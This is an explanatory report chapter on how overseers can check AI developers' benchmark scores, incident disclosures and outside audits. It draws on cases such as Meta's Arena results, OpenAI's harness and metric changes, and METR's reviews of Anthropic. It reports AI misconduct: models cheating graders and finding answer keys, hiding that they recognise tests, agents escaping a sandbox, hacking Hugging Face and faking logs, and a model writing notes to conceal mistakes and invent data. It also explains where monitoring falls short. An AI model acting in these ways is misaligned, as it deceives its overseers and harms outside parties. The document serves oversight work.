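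Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the *Financial Times* that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks (The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*). He criticised much else about Meta's AI work in the same interview, but his account fits what happened on the Arena and is better evidence of intent than any of the scores. In Epoch AI's re-test, Maverick had the largest excess of the eight models, but at 2.8 points it was only one standard error, so a re-test of that one benchmark would not have exposed the manipulation LeCun described.

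### A gap that both sides disclosed

The same version of a model can also have two very different scores. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark that places a model in unfamiliar game-like environments without telling it the rules or the goal. The ARC Prize Foundation, which created the benchmark, tests each model with a standard harness that lets the model carry forward notes of its choice. The foundation also tested OpenAI's models with an adapted harness, which preserves the model's reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations.

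| Model | Standard harness | Adapted harness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) | 70.3% | 100% |

The first row comes from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model to reach 100% (TecStudio, *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas*, 2026). Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) reports that it needed the adapted harness to do so.

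OpenAI argues that a benchmark always measures a model together with the software around it. One of its earlier models, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored only 7.8% because the standard harness discarded its reasoning after every action, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize replied that a common setup makes comparisons fair. The higher score is a better guide to what a customer can achieve with OpenAI's software, while the lower one is a better basis for comparing developers.

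ARC Prize published both scores on the day OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, so nobody had to investigate to find the gap (The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*). The opening of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement gave only the 99.9%, and most readers would have seen only that score if OpenAI had been the only source. The company did acknowledge that the choice of harness affects scores.

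A gap of 30 points could also mislead in the opposite direction. Developers want high scores on tests of useful abilities, but a low score is more convenient for them on a test of whether a model can help with a cyberattack. A developer could get a low score without falsifying anything by using a weak harness. An overseer should therefore ask how hard the developer tried to bring out the dangerous ability, as well as what the score was.

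OpenAI also altered several figures in the same announcement after publishing it. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of the page. OpenAI changed GPT-6 Astra's reported hallucination rate (how often it makes things up) from 4.2% to 2%, then back to 4.2%. It lowered a rival Anthropic model's score on a mathematics benchmark from 87.8% to 78%, then raised it to 83%. One score for GPT-5.6 Sol doubled because the new figure came from a setting that customers could not buy, and OpenAI said it was considering reversing that change.

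OpenAI said the changes were corrections and that most evaluations vary by a few points between runs. The reversals fit hurried corrections better than a plan to deceive, and two of Anthropic's scores on a health benchmark went up. A dated list of corrections would have avoided the suspicion, but outsiders could reconstruct the changes only from a copy of the page that an internet archive had saved.

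The announcement also states that each score is the highest the model achieved at any effort level, a setting for how long it may think. If five levels were equally good and each score had a standard error of 2 points, reporting the highest would add about 2.3 points to the result on average. Outsiders cannot correct for this in OpenAI's own hallucination test. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, told Forlini that the test's documentation does not even give the number of questions.

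### Questions the model has already seen

A developer can train a model on benchmark questions without meaning to, because training text includes much of the public internet, where those questions circulate. Outsiders who repeat the test will then confirm the developer's high score, even if the model would fail on new questions of the same kind.

The natural comparison is between old questions and new ones. Suppose a model answers 90% of 200 published questions correctly but only 80% of 200 new ones. The standard error of the difference is

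√(0.9 × 0.1 / 200 + 0.8 × 0.2 / 200) ≈ 3.5 points,

so the gap of 10 points is 2.8 standard errors. The null model is that the two sets are equally hard, which a tester could check with older models whose training ended before either set was published. If those models also do 10 points worse on the new set, the new questions are simply harder.

ARC Prize tries to prevent the problem by keeping some of its tasks private. It checks that tasks are reasonable by giving them to people. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that each task in ARC-AGI-2, the predecessor of ARC-AGI-3, was solved by at least two members of the public. However, outsiders cannot look for mistakes in the private tasks.

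Developers can also train for the style of a test without using its questions. Singh and colleagues trained a model on varying amounts of Arena data and tested it on ArenaHard, a set of questions similar to Arena's. The model won 23.5% of comparisons when trained without Arena data and 49.9% when Arena data made up 70% of the training mixture. It gained little on other kinds of task. LMArena objects that ArenaHard has only 500 questions and uses a language model as the judge, so the result may not carry over to votes by real people. This is a fair reason to doubt the size of the gain, but the experiment still shows that a score can improve much more than the general ability it is supposed to represent.

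### When the model itself games the test

A model that works with tools can cheat on a test without its developer's help. Hamin and Edelman define cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the evaluator implemented it. They searched old test records at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body, and found that some models had looked up the answers and others had satisfied the automatic grader without doing the work.

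Successful cheating was rare on most of the benchmarks examined. It accounted for at least 0.3% of attempts on the public cybersecurity benchmark Cybench, at least 0.3% on SWE-bench Verified (combining two methods of cheating), and at least 4.8% on an internal cybersecurity benchmark. The true rates may be higher, because the search may have missed cases. Cheating can affect results much more elsewhere. According to NIST, when the company Scale AI blocked models' access to a website that hosts many benchmarks, their performance fell by about 15%.

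More recent cases involve models that identify the test. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had worked out which web-research benchmark it was taking, found the answer key and used it. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) collects this and other evidence of evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. LayerLens, a company that sells evaluation tools, wrote in its blog post *The Score on the Box* that GPT-5.6 Sol, also from 2026, had the highest rate of gaming tests that the independent evaluator METR had ever found.

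Measurements of evaluation awareness vary with the method. Using a technique for reading a model's internal activity, Anthropic found signs of evaluation awareness in about 26% of SWE-bench Verified problems and 16% of problems in a test of destructive coding, but in under 1% of real conversations. In about 9% of records from one test, a later model, Claude Opus 4.7, mentioned that it might be in an evaluation.

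A model's written output is a poor guide to whether it has recognised an evaluation. The UK AI Security Institute found that Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions (O'Brien, in *Evaluation Awareness*). For its predecessor, the figures were 72% and 11%.

Recognising a test affects a model's results only if the model then behaves differently. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite an experiment by OpenAI and the evaluator Apollo Research in which a model did. It took more covert actions when the researchers suppressed its reasoning about being tested, and fewer when they added such reasoning.

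Vishwarupe and colleagues measure the effect as the rate of a behaviour in test-like situations minus its rate in ordinary use. In their hypothetical example, a model schemes in 5% of tests, below a safety limit of 10%. If the difference is −20 percentage points, the rate in ordinary use is 25%. More tests of the same kind would only make the 5% estimate more precise.

Averaging scores over test-like and ordinary situations does not solve this. One model might behave well in every test and badly in every ordinary conversation, while another behaves well half the time in both. Both models would score 50% on an equal mix of the two situations, so the tester has to report a separate score for each situation.

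Only about 50 trials of each kind would be needed for an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as 5% against 25%. Creating ordinary-looking trials is much harder, because a model that recognises those as tests too will behave well in both groups. Some tasks, such as competition puzzles, have no ordinary equivalent.

This uncertainty affects the safety results in OpenAI's announcement. A new test measured whether a model goes beyond its authorised target when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time (without the safeguards that OpenAI adds to its products) and GPT-6 Astra 0%. A result of 0% in 100 trials would still be compatible with a true rate of about 3%, and it wouldn't rule out that the newer model recognised the test. The fall from 48% is far too large to be chance, but it may overstate the improvement in ordinary use.

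A model that behaves better in tests than in ordinary use has much the same effect as Volkswagen's software, but its developer's responsibility is different. Volkswagen chose settings that matched the official tests, whereas a model can learn to recognise a benchmark in training without its developer programming it to. An American-style definition of a defeat device, based on effects, might cover such a model, but the English judgment of 2026 requires a purpose that would usually be missing. The developer can also report the score in good faith. It becomes responsible for a false claim if it knows from its own records that the model cheated or behaved differently, and still presents the score as evidence of how the model will behave in ordinary use.

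## Checking incident disclosures for omissions

Outsiders can check a benchmark score by running the test again, but an undisclosed incident leaves no figure to test or reproduce. The overseer therefore has to estimate how many reports there should have been, then find out whether the developer knew about the missing incidents and had to report them. A developer can also report an incident but leave out the worst part of it.

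### A crash report without the dragging

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over with her trapped underneath and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres). Cruise reported the crash to the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, as companies are required to do, but left out the dragging.

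Cruise staff also showed regulators a video. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said the footage it saw ended when the car first stopped, and that it learned of the dragging from another government agency. The department then obtained the full video and suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. Cruise disputed this account. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise hired to investigate, found that staff had tried to play the whole video but had trouble with the internet connection. They didn't mention the dragging aloud, although more than 100 employees knew about it.

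Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an adversarial attitude to regulators, and did not find that anyone had meant to deceive them. But in November 2024, Cruise admitted in an agreement with federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation, and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine.

A count of Cruise's crashes would not have exposed the omission, because the count included this crash. The omission was discovered because one agency knew something that Cruise had not told another. It was then easy to classify, since the reporting rule plainly covered the crash. The rules for AI developers allow them to lawfully withhold much more.

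### What developers must report

California's SB 53 requires developers of the largest models to report any "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The law's text, as copied in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), recognises four kinds of incident:

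- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (its trained parameters), alters them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. The law reserves "catastrophic" for single events that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of damage.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
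- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit the deception.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and shares some key definitions with California's law, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Developers must report an incident within 72 hours, or within 24 if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. PolicyRisk's *New York S 8828* explains that the 72 hours begin when the developer determines, or reasonably believes, that an incident has happened. A developer therefore can't postpone the deadline by waiting until it is certain.

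The EU AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents "without undue delay". It counts a single death, or serious harm to health, property or the environment, as a serious incident, so it covers incidents well below California's catastrophic threshold.

The Californian definition left out a large incident in July 2026. AI agents (models that carry out tasks with tools) escaped from an OpenAI test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 700 agents took part. A deputy director of the Office of Emergency Services told a hearing in August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

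KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* gives two reasons why the law didn't apply: it covers only incidents that kill, injure or cause catastrophic harm, and it excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. The first reason is mostly right, but the second overstates the exclusion, which applies only to deception in an evaluation designed to elicit it, whereas OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. Mission Local reports that the agents faked parts of their activity logs. One could argue that this deceived OpenAI's monitoring and belongs in the law's fourth category, although OpenAI would still have had to see a materially higher catastrophic risk in it.

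OpenAI disclosed the break-in voluntarily. Under the state's reading of the law, it was not required to report it. KQED pointed out in July that silence from other developers, including Meta, did not mean they had no such incidents. Meta disclosed one within days, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

SB 53 also exempts incident reports from public-records requests, so outsiders can't tell whether a developer filed a report, had nothing to file, or broke the law by not filing. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly summary, but only with anonymised and aggregated information.

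The 15-day reporting period starts when a developer discovers an incident, so a developer that does little monitoring will find and report few incidents. A wider definition of an incident would not change that. In November 2026 a state report recommended expanding incident reporting and requiring independent oversight, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), but neither recommendation is law yet.

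### Estimating the total from two lists

Capture-recapture, a method biologists use to estimate how many fish are in a lake, also works on lists of incidents. The biologists catch some fish, mark and release them, and then catch a second batch. If 40% of the second batch have marks, the first catch was probably about 40% of all the fish.

Suppose a developer lists 40 incidents and outsiders, such as journalists and the companies affected, list 25. Ten incidents are on both lists. The developer has therefore listed 10 of the outsiders' 25, or 40%. If it has also listed 40% of all incidents, the total is

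40 × 25 / 10 = 100.

The two lists together contain 55 different incidents, so with an estimated total of about 100, about 45 are on neither list. The estimated total has a standard error of about 21, which gives a 95% range of roughly 60 to 140 incidents.

The calculation assumes that an incident on one list is no more likely than any other to be on the second. Conspicuous incidents usually violate this. If an agent takes down a public website, the developer will probably notice and so will a journalist, but both may miss an agent that quietly copies a file. In the following example, the true total is 150:

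| Type of incident | True number | Developer's list | Outsiders' list | On both lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conspicuous | 50 | 30 | 15 | 9 |
| Obscure | 100 | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| All | 150 | 40 | 25 | 10 |

The totals in the last row are the same as before, so the estimate is again 100, which is 50 too low. An analyst who can tell the two types apart can apply the formula to each separately and get the right total of 150 (30 × 15 / 9 = 50 and 10 × 10 / 1 = 100). But the second estimate is based on a single match, so one match more or less would change it greatly. The method also fails for incidents that no outsider could see, such as one confined to a developer's own training cluster.

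Other mistakes push the estimate up. If two of the ten matches go unrecognised because the lists describe the same event differently, the estimate rises from 100 to 125. AI incidents would be hard to match because one list might count the Hugging Face break-in as one incident, while another might count each intrusion into a server. Journalists who look for what a developer has not published will also reduce the overlap and inflate the estimate.

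California is well placed to try the method. Under SB 53, the Office of Emergency Services takes incident reports from the public as well as from developers, and developers' employees have a protected way to report. The state could match incidents across these sources, but outsiders will have only anonymised totals. A large estimate of missing incidents would still not show that a developer had hidden anything, because it might never have discovered them or had to report them.

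### Under-reporting in other fields

Workplace injuries are a good comparison, because employers record them and have reasons to keep the numbers low. In *How Much Work-Related Injury and Illness Is Missed by the Current National Surveillance System?*, Rosenman and colleagues (2006) used Michigan data from 1999 to 2001. They matched the firms and workers in the official national survey, which relies on employers' records, with four other sources, including workers' compensation claims. The survey had missed 61% of the injuries and illnesses, or as much as 68% when they included a capture-recapture estimate of the cases missing from every source. Failed matches could explain part of this, but probably not most of it.

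In *Organizational Injury Rate Underreporting*, Probst, Brubaker and Barsotti (2008) studied 38 contractors on one large American construction site. They compared the injury logs that employers must keep by law with workers' medical claims recorded by a shared insurance plan. They also surveyed workers about how seriously each firm took safety. Firms that scored poorly on the survey had left out 81% of the injuries that belonged in their logs, compared with 47% at firms that scored well.

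This difference can reverse a ranking. If a careless firm and a careful firm each had 100 injuries, the careless one would report 19 and the careful one 53. A regulator who relied on the reports would inspect the careful firm instead of the careless one.

Neither study measured intent. A 2012 report by the inspector general of the US health department, *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm*, comes closer to explaining why harm goes unreported. Doctors reviewed the records of a sample of older and disabled patients who left hospital in October 2008, and identified cases in which medical care had harmed the patient. The hospitals' reporting systems had captured about 14% of these. According to the hospitals' administrators, staff had not thought of the event as something to report in another 62% of cases, and in about 25% they would normally have reported it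 but did not.

Most of the missing hospital reports therefore came from a misunderstanding about what counted as a reportable incident. The percentages don't carry over directly to AI developers, because there are few of them, and they are large and monitor their systems extensively. But the hospital results make it unwise to assume that a missing report was withheld to deceive, or that a developer that discloses few incidents has a good safety record.

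### A developer that reports nothing

An overseer can also compare a developer's count with the rate at its peers. Suppose other developers report three incidents per million hours of agent activity. A developer whose agents worked for two million hours should have had about six, but it reports none. If incidents happen independently and at a steady rate, the chance of having none when the expected number is *λ* is

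P(0) = e^(−*λ*),

which for six is 0.25%. That is a red flag, although the probability that the developer is hiding something also depends on the base rate of concealment.

The 0.25% figure depends on the assumption that the developer's models are as risky as its peers'. The best data on whether models differ in risk come from the UK AI Security Institute, which recorded both the incidents and the number of test runs in which they could have happened. *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026), a study of AI incidents disclosed between February and September 2026, summarises the institute's report of 4 August. In 122 cybersecurity test runs with internet access, agents took 19 unauthorised actions, such as inventing identities to persuade a software maintainer to accept malicious code. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them in 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two in 35.

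At Mythos 5's rate, GPT-5.6 Sol would have taken about 14 unauthorised actions. Under the formula's assumptions, the chance of it taking two or fewer is about one in 10,000. The same institute counted both models' actions, so the difference came from how the models behaved. An overseer who had only the two developers' own counts might have wrongly concluded that OpenAI was concealing a dozen incidents.

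Safeguards can make an even larger difference. The institute had switched off the developers' cybersecurity filters. Lemieux and Abouzeid also cite OpenAI's finding that the setup it uses for its products reduced misbehaviour a hundredfold. With such safeguards, a developer's expected number would fall from six to 0.06, so a report of zero would not be surprising.

Incidents also cluster. The 19 unauthorised actions happened in ten runs, or about two per affected run. If the developer's six expected incidents cluster in the same way, they amount to about three independent events, and the chance of no incidents rises from 0.25% to 4%.

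The peers' rate is uncertain when it is based on only a few incidents. Suppose a single peer had six incidents and the developer, with the same amount of agent activity, reported none. If both are equally risky, each incident was equally likely to happen at either developer, so the chance that all six happened at the peer is 1/2⁶, or 1.6%. The developer may also have reported none because it gives its agents safer tasks, uses a narrower definition of an incident, or monitors its agents too little to notice one.

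Few overseers could do even this calculation today, because they don't know how much activity to divide by. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* proposes that developers report what share of their internal computing (measured in operations, chip-hours or tokens) goes to the models they use for sensitive work, and how long these models run without human steering. But to calculate a rate, the overseer would also need the total number of hours or tokens, which developers would probably disclose only in confidence.

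### Watching a fifth of the activity

A developer's monitoring can provide an estimate of its total incidents without a comparison to other developers. If it monitors a representative 20% of its agents' activity and finds two incidents, there were probably about 2 / 0.2 = 10 in total. If the developer discloses the two incidents but not the 20%, the number is true but most readers will misunderstand it.

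An estimate of total incidents from so few cases is very rough. If a monitor with 20% coverage finds two incidents, any total from 2 to 33 is compatible with that result at the 95% level. Finding none is also weak reassurance, because if 13 separate incidents occurred, the same monitor would miss all of them about 5% of the time (0.8¹³).

The monitor may also miss incidents in the activity it does cover. If it detects only half of them, the estimate doubles to 20. The estimate also depends on the monitored 20% being representative. A developer that monitors its riskiest tasks will find more than a fifth of the incidents, so dividing by 0.2 would give too high a total. The total would be too low if the developer monitored only ordinary office tasks. An overseer should therefore ask both how much the developer monitors and how it chose what to monitor.

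Repeated incidents are easier to detect. If an agent does the same forbidden thing in 20 separate tasks, monitoring a random fifth of them has a 99% chance of catching it at least once. Low coverage is therefore worst at finding rare incidents, which can be the most serious.

### What disclosures missed in 2026

Lemieux and Abouzeid found that OpenAI's monitors covered 20% of samples in the training runs behind two of the cases it disclosed. In one case, which they trace to OpenAI's report *Encouraging Deception in Compaction Summaries*, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote notes to itself during training. Some of the notes contained instructions to conceal mistakes, and in one the model proposed inventing historical data and being "transparent only if asked". A monitor caught this six weeks later.

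OpenAI warned in September that its reports should not be taken to reflect how often such misbehaviour occurs. Even without that warning, it would be wrong to estimate the total by multiplying the number of reported incidents by five, because the coverage figure applies to particular training runs and a single incident can extend over many samples.

On 30 July, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had reached real computer systems during hacking exercises. The models had been told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it open. A later review found a fourth incident that the first scan of the records had missed, which means the first scan found at most three-quarters of the cases. Anthropic included the fourth incident in an assessment dated 9 September.

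The September assessment also changed the explanation of the incidents. In July, Anthropic had called them closer to an operational failure than a failure of the model, partly because the models had said they were in a simulation. In September, it concluded that the models' reasoning had been biased towards believing this. The events were not in doubt either time, so an overseer can reasonably give more weight to a developer's early account of events than to its early account of their causes.

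Outsiders found other omissions. In public records from a website-scanning service, the research group Transluce found AI agents probing public data providers for security flaws. According to Lemieux and Abouzeid, this finding moved the earliest known such activity from May 2026 back to March, and possibly to November 2025. Transluce attributes only some of the activity to OpenAI. Mission Local reports that in September, Reuters linked OpenAI to an undisclosed incident in May in which agents had hijacked a German website.

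None of these gaps establishes falsification. OpenAI said in September that reviewing its agents' logs would take months and that it was notifying dozens of third parties, so it evidently did not know everything its agents had done. But one of its teams had noticed problematic behaviour in late May, about seven weeks before Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI connected its agents to the break-in on 20 July and said so publicly the next day. The early warning shows that OpenAI failed to follow up, but not that it knew in May what its agents would do in July.

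*Deviant Machines* covers only 18 cases that somebody both noticed and disclosed, so it can't show how many incidents remain unknown. Lemieux and Abouzeid recommend counting contained cases as well as failures, as the UK institute did when it reported all 122 runs. A regulator could require developers to report both counts, along with the share of activity they monitored and how they chose what to monitor. It would have to avoid treating a high count as bad in itself, since a developer can lower its count by monitoring less.

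## Auditors: field experiments and outside reviews of AI developers

When a suspicious run of digits or an improbably low count of incidents gives an overseer a reason to look closer, somebody has to open the records, repeat the measurements or question the staff. Regulators seldom have enough inspectors, so they often rely on private auditors, whom the inspected firm usually chooses and pays. An auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to report what the firm wants, so the audit may be little more reliable than the self-report it was meant to check.

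### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The main experiment on this problem took place in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, highly polluting plants there have had to hire an auditor, who visits three times a year, measures pollution in the air and wastewater, and reports to the state regulator. The regulator can disqualify auditors who file false reports. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type, cost around 40,000, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

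Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a reform. They drew lots among 633 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, separately in each region, and then removed those that turned out not to need an audit. This left 233 plants under new rules and 240 under the old ones. The new rules had four parts:

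- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' measurements. They came unannounced, typically about ten days after the auditor.
- In the second year, pay depended on how well an auditor's readings matched the engineers'. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

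Near the end of the second year, the engineers also visited some plants under the old rules, where the auditors did not expect a check. For particulates in chimney gas, the table gives the share of readings between 75% and 100% of the legal limit:

| | Auditors' readings | Engineers' readings |
|---|---|---|
| Old rules | 73% | 19% |
| New rules | 39% | 14% |

Under the old rules, auditors reported only 7% of plants above the limit, while the engineers found 59%. The clustering of auditors' readings just under the limit would not have proved falsification by itself, because plants might have cleaned their exhaust just enough to comply, or the regulator might have chosen a limit that most plants could narrowly meet. Either way, the engineers' readings would have clustered there too. The engineers also found more very clean plants than the auditors had reported. Apparently some auditors wrote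 down a figure just under the limit without measuring, even for plants that were well below it.

Plant operators knew when the auditor was coming but not when the engineers were, so some may have run their filters harder for the auditor. Part of the gap between the two sets of readings could therefore reflect cleaner air on the day of the auditor's visit. This is unlikely to explain the difference between results under the old and new rules, because operators in both groups knew the auditor's dates in advance.

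Across all pollutants, auditors under the old rules falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The reform reduced this by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and these firms reported more violations at the plants under the new rules. The reform therefore did not work simply by attracting more honest auditors.

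About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants under the new rules. This result is less certain than the one on false reports, because it depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme 1% of readings, the difference fell to 0.11, which is barely significant. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed, because most of the reduction came from plants far above it.

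### Which part of the reform worked

The lottery decided which plants got the whole package, so the experiment shows that the package worked but not which part was responsible. The timing suggests that the accuracy bonus mattered. When the bonus began, at the start of the second year, reported pollution jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the plants under the new rules and did not jump at the others. But the researchers did not randomise the bonus separately, so anything else that changed for those plants then could also have caused the jump.

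The bonus was probably too small to work on its own. Duflo and colleagues estimate that an auditor who skipped the measurements saved about 26,000 rupees per audit in travel and laboratory charges. The highest and lowest rates of pay differed by only 17,500 rupees. Auditors presumably also feared losing their place in the scheme or their licence.

Higher pay alone would probably not have worked either, because without checks an auditor could simply have kept the extra money. Duflo and colleagues cite a study of hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires that found higher wages reduced corruption only when an audit was reasonably likely. They argue that the other parts also depend on one another. For example, repeat measurements give an auditor little reason to be strict if plants can still choose a lenient one.

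The experiment lasted only two years, and over a longer period the engineers might have begun to collude with the auditors. The reform also did nothing about plants that filed no audit report, which made up roughly three in ten in each group. Duflo and colleagues found signs that, under the old rules, these included especially dirty plants.

### When a false report pays

A simple inequality describes when an overseer can expect to deter false reports. Let *p* be the probability that the overseer detects a false report, *F* what the reporter then loses, and *g* what the reporter gains from an undetected one. Reporting falsely does not pay if

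*pF* > *g*.

Suppose a false report is worth $100,000, and the overseer inspects 100 of 1,000 reports at random. If an inspection always exposes a false report, *p* is 10% and the penalty has to exceed $1 million.

Statistical screening can raise *p* without more inspectors. In the earlier example, where 50 of the 1,000 reports are false, 100 random audits find about 5 false reports. Auditing only the roughly 88 reports that the test flags finds about 40, and leaves about 12 audits unused. For ordinary falsifiers, *p* rises from 10% to about 80%, and a penalty of just $125,000 is enough to deter them.

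But a reporter who knows the test can run it on invented figures and adjust them until they pass. With only 12 spare visits for 912 unflagged reports, this reporter has a 1.3% chance of being inspected, so the penalty would have to be 76 times the gain to deter falsification. If the overseer visits only half of the flagged reports and spends the other 56 visits on unflagged ones, the chance rises to about 6%, but the overseer then finds about 21 false reports instead of 40. The best division of visits depends on how many falsifiers are likely to know the test. Unless the test is secret, it seems wise to keep a good number of random visits.

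The penalty matters as much as the chance of detection. In Kenya, World Bank auditors classed about half of the transactions they examined as suspected fraud, yet nobody went to prison. In Gujarat, the size of the penalties probably explains why the dirtiest plants cut their pollution most. When inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, the regulator threatened closure or cut off the plant's electricity over 70% of the time. It did so less than 10% of the time for plants that were over the limit but below 1.5 times it. Accurate audits therefore gave a plant slightly over the limit little reason to pay to clean up.

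### METR inside Anthropic

Nobody has run a comparable experiment on auditors of AI developers. The closest thing to an audit record is a series of reviews of Anthropic by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models. The series began with the *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Anthropic's report argued that the risk of sabotage from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible, and Anthropic gave METR drafts with and without redactions. METR acknowledged that its methods would have failed against a developer who tried to game the review.

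In March, METR (2026) found that Anthropic had generally represented the evidence clearly in a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6. In May, METR (2026) judged that another Anthropic report, on the risks of automating AI research, did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on an internal survey about the use of its models, but METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of problems such as its sample size and framing.

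The most extensive review is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. METR put the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff on it for eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR held about 15 interviews with Anthropic employees and examined internal data on benchmark results, training compute, staff numbers and AI use.

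METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised METR. The estimate rests mainly on Anthropic's version of an index of model capabilities. Bot Mutiny reports that scores on this index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, it got 1.4, which is below the 95% interval, so the choice of which models to include matters at least as much as chance. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, but called this figure substantially uncertain.

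These figures come from an outsider's analysis of the company's data, which is weaker evidence than an independent measurement. A reviewer with this kind of access can discover that the data do not support a claim, but may not discover that the data are false. It would be difficult to falsify benchmark results, compute records and staff numbers so that they agreed with one another and with 15 interviews, but METR's review was not intended to rule that out.

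Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information before publication. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had kept the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

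The company's reason is plausible, since details of how to speed up AI research would be valuable to competitors. But readers cannot check METR's reasoning without the evidence, which matters because METR itself thought much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations.

### An understated acceleration

On the same day, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers a report Anthropic had released in August. METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that these models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR had also seen a private version of the report, and it found that the public version understated the acceleration.

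*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares Anthropic's public and private wording. Anthropic publicly acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Its central estimate in the private version was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true factor exceeded two. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

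This is not falsification, because Anthropic's best estimate was below two. Its staff had doubts about the estimate but did not know it was wrong. Leaving those doubts out of the public version would be falsification only if a rule required Anthropic to publish them and it deliberately left them out.

The public wording is closer to selective reporting, because the sentence was defensible but omitted a qualification that would have changed how people read it. It would count as selective reporting only if Anthropic left the qualification out because it was unfavourable, and the two texts do not show why Anthropic worded them differently. METR's estimate of about two for October is not evidence that the August figure was false, since the pace may have increased between the two months.

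METR found this discrepancy because Anthropic let it read the private version of the report. No statistical test of the public version could have found it. If hundreds of developers reported figures just short of a round number, the clustering might look suspicious, but a single figure can't show clustering.

### Four levels of audit

An auditor's favourable conclusion means little unless readers know what the auditor could have detected. Brundage and colleagues therefore define four "AI Assurance Levels" in their January 2026 proposal. Their cost estimates are very rough.

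| Level | Typical length | Access | Cost | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months | Tests of one system, limited internal information | $300,000–600,000 | Any intentional concealment |
| 2 | Months | Internal documents, samples of logs, interviews across the company | $1 million or more | Undisclosed training runs, sophisticated fraud |
| 3 | Several years | Full access to all models, authority to examine any decision | Several million dollars a year | Tampering with the monitoring itself |
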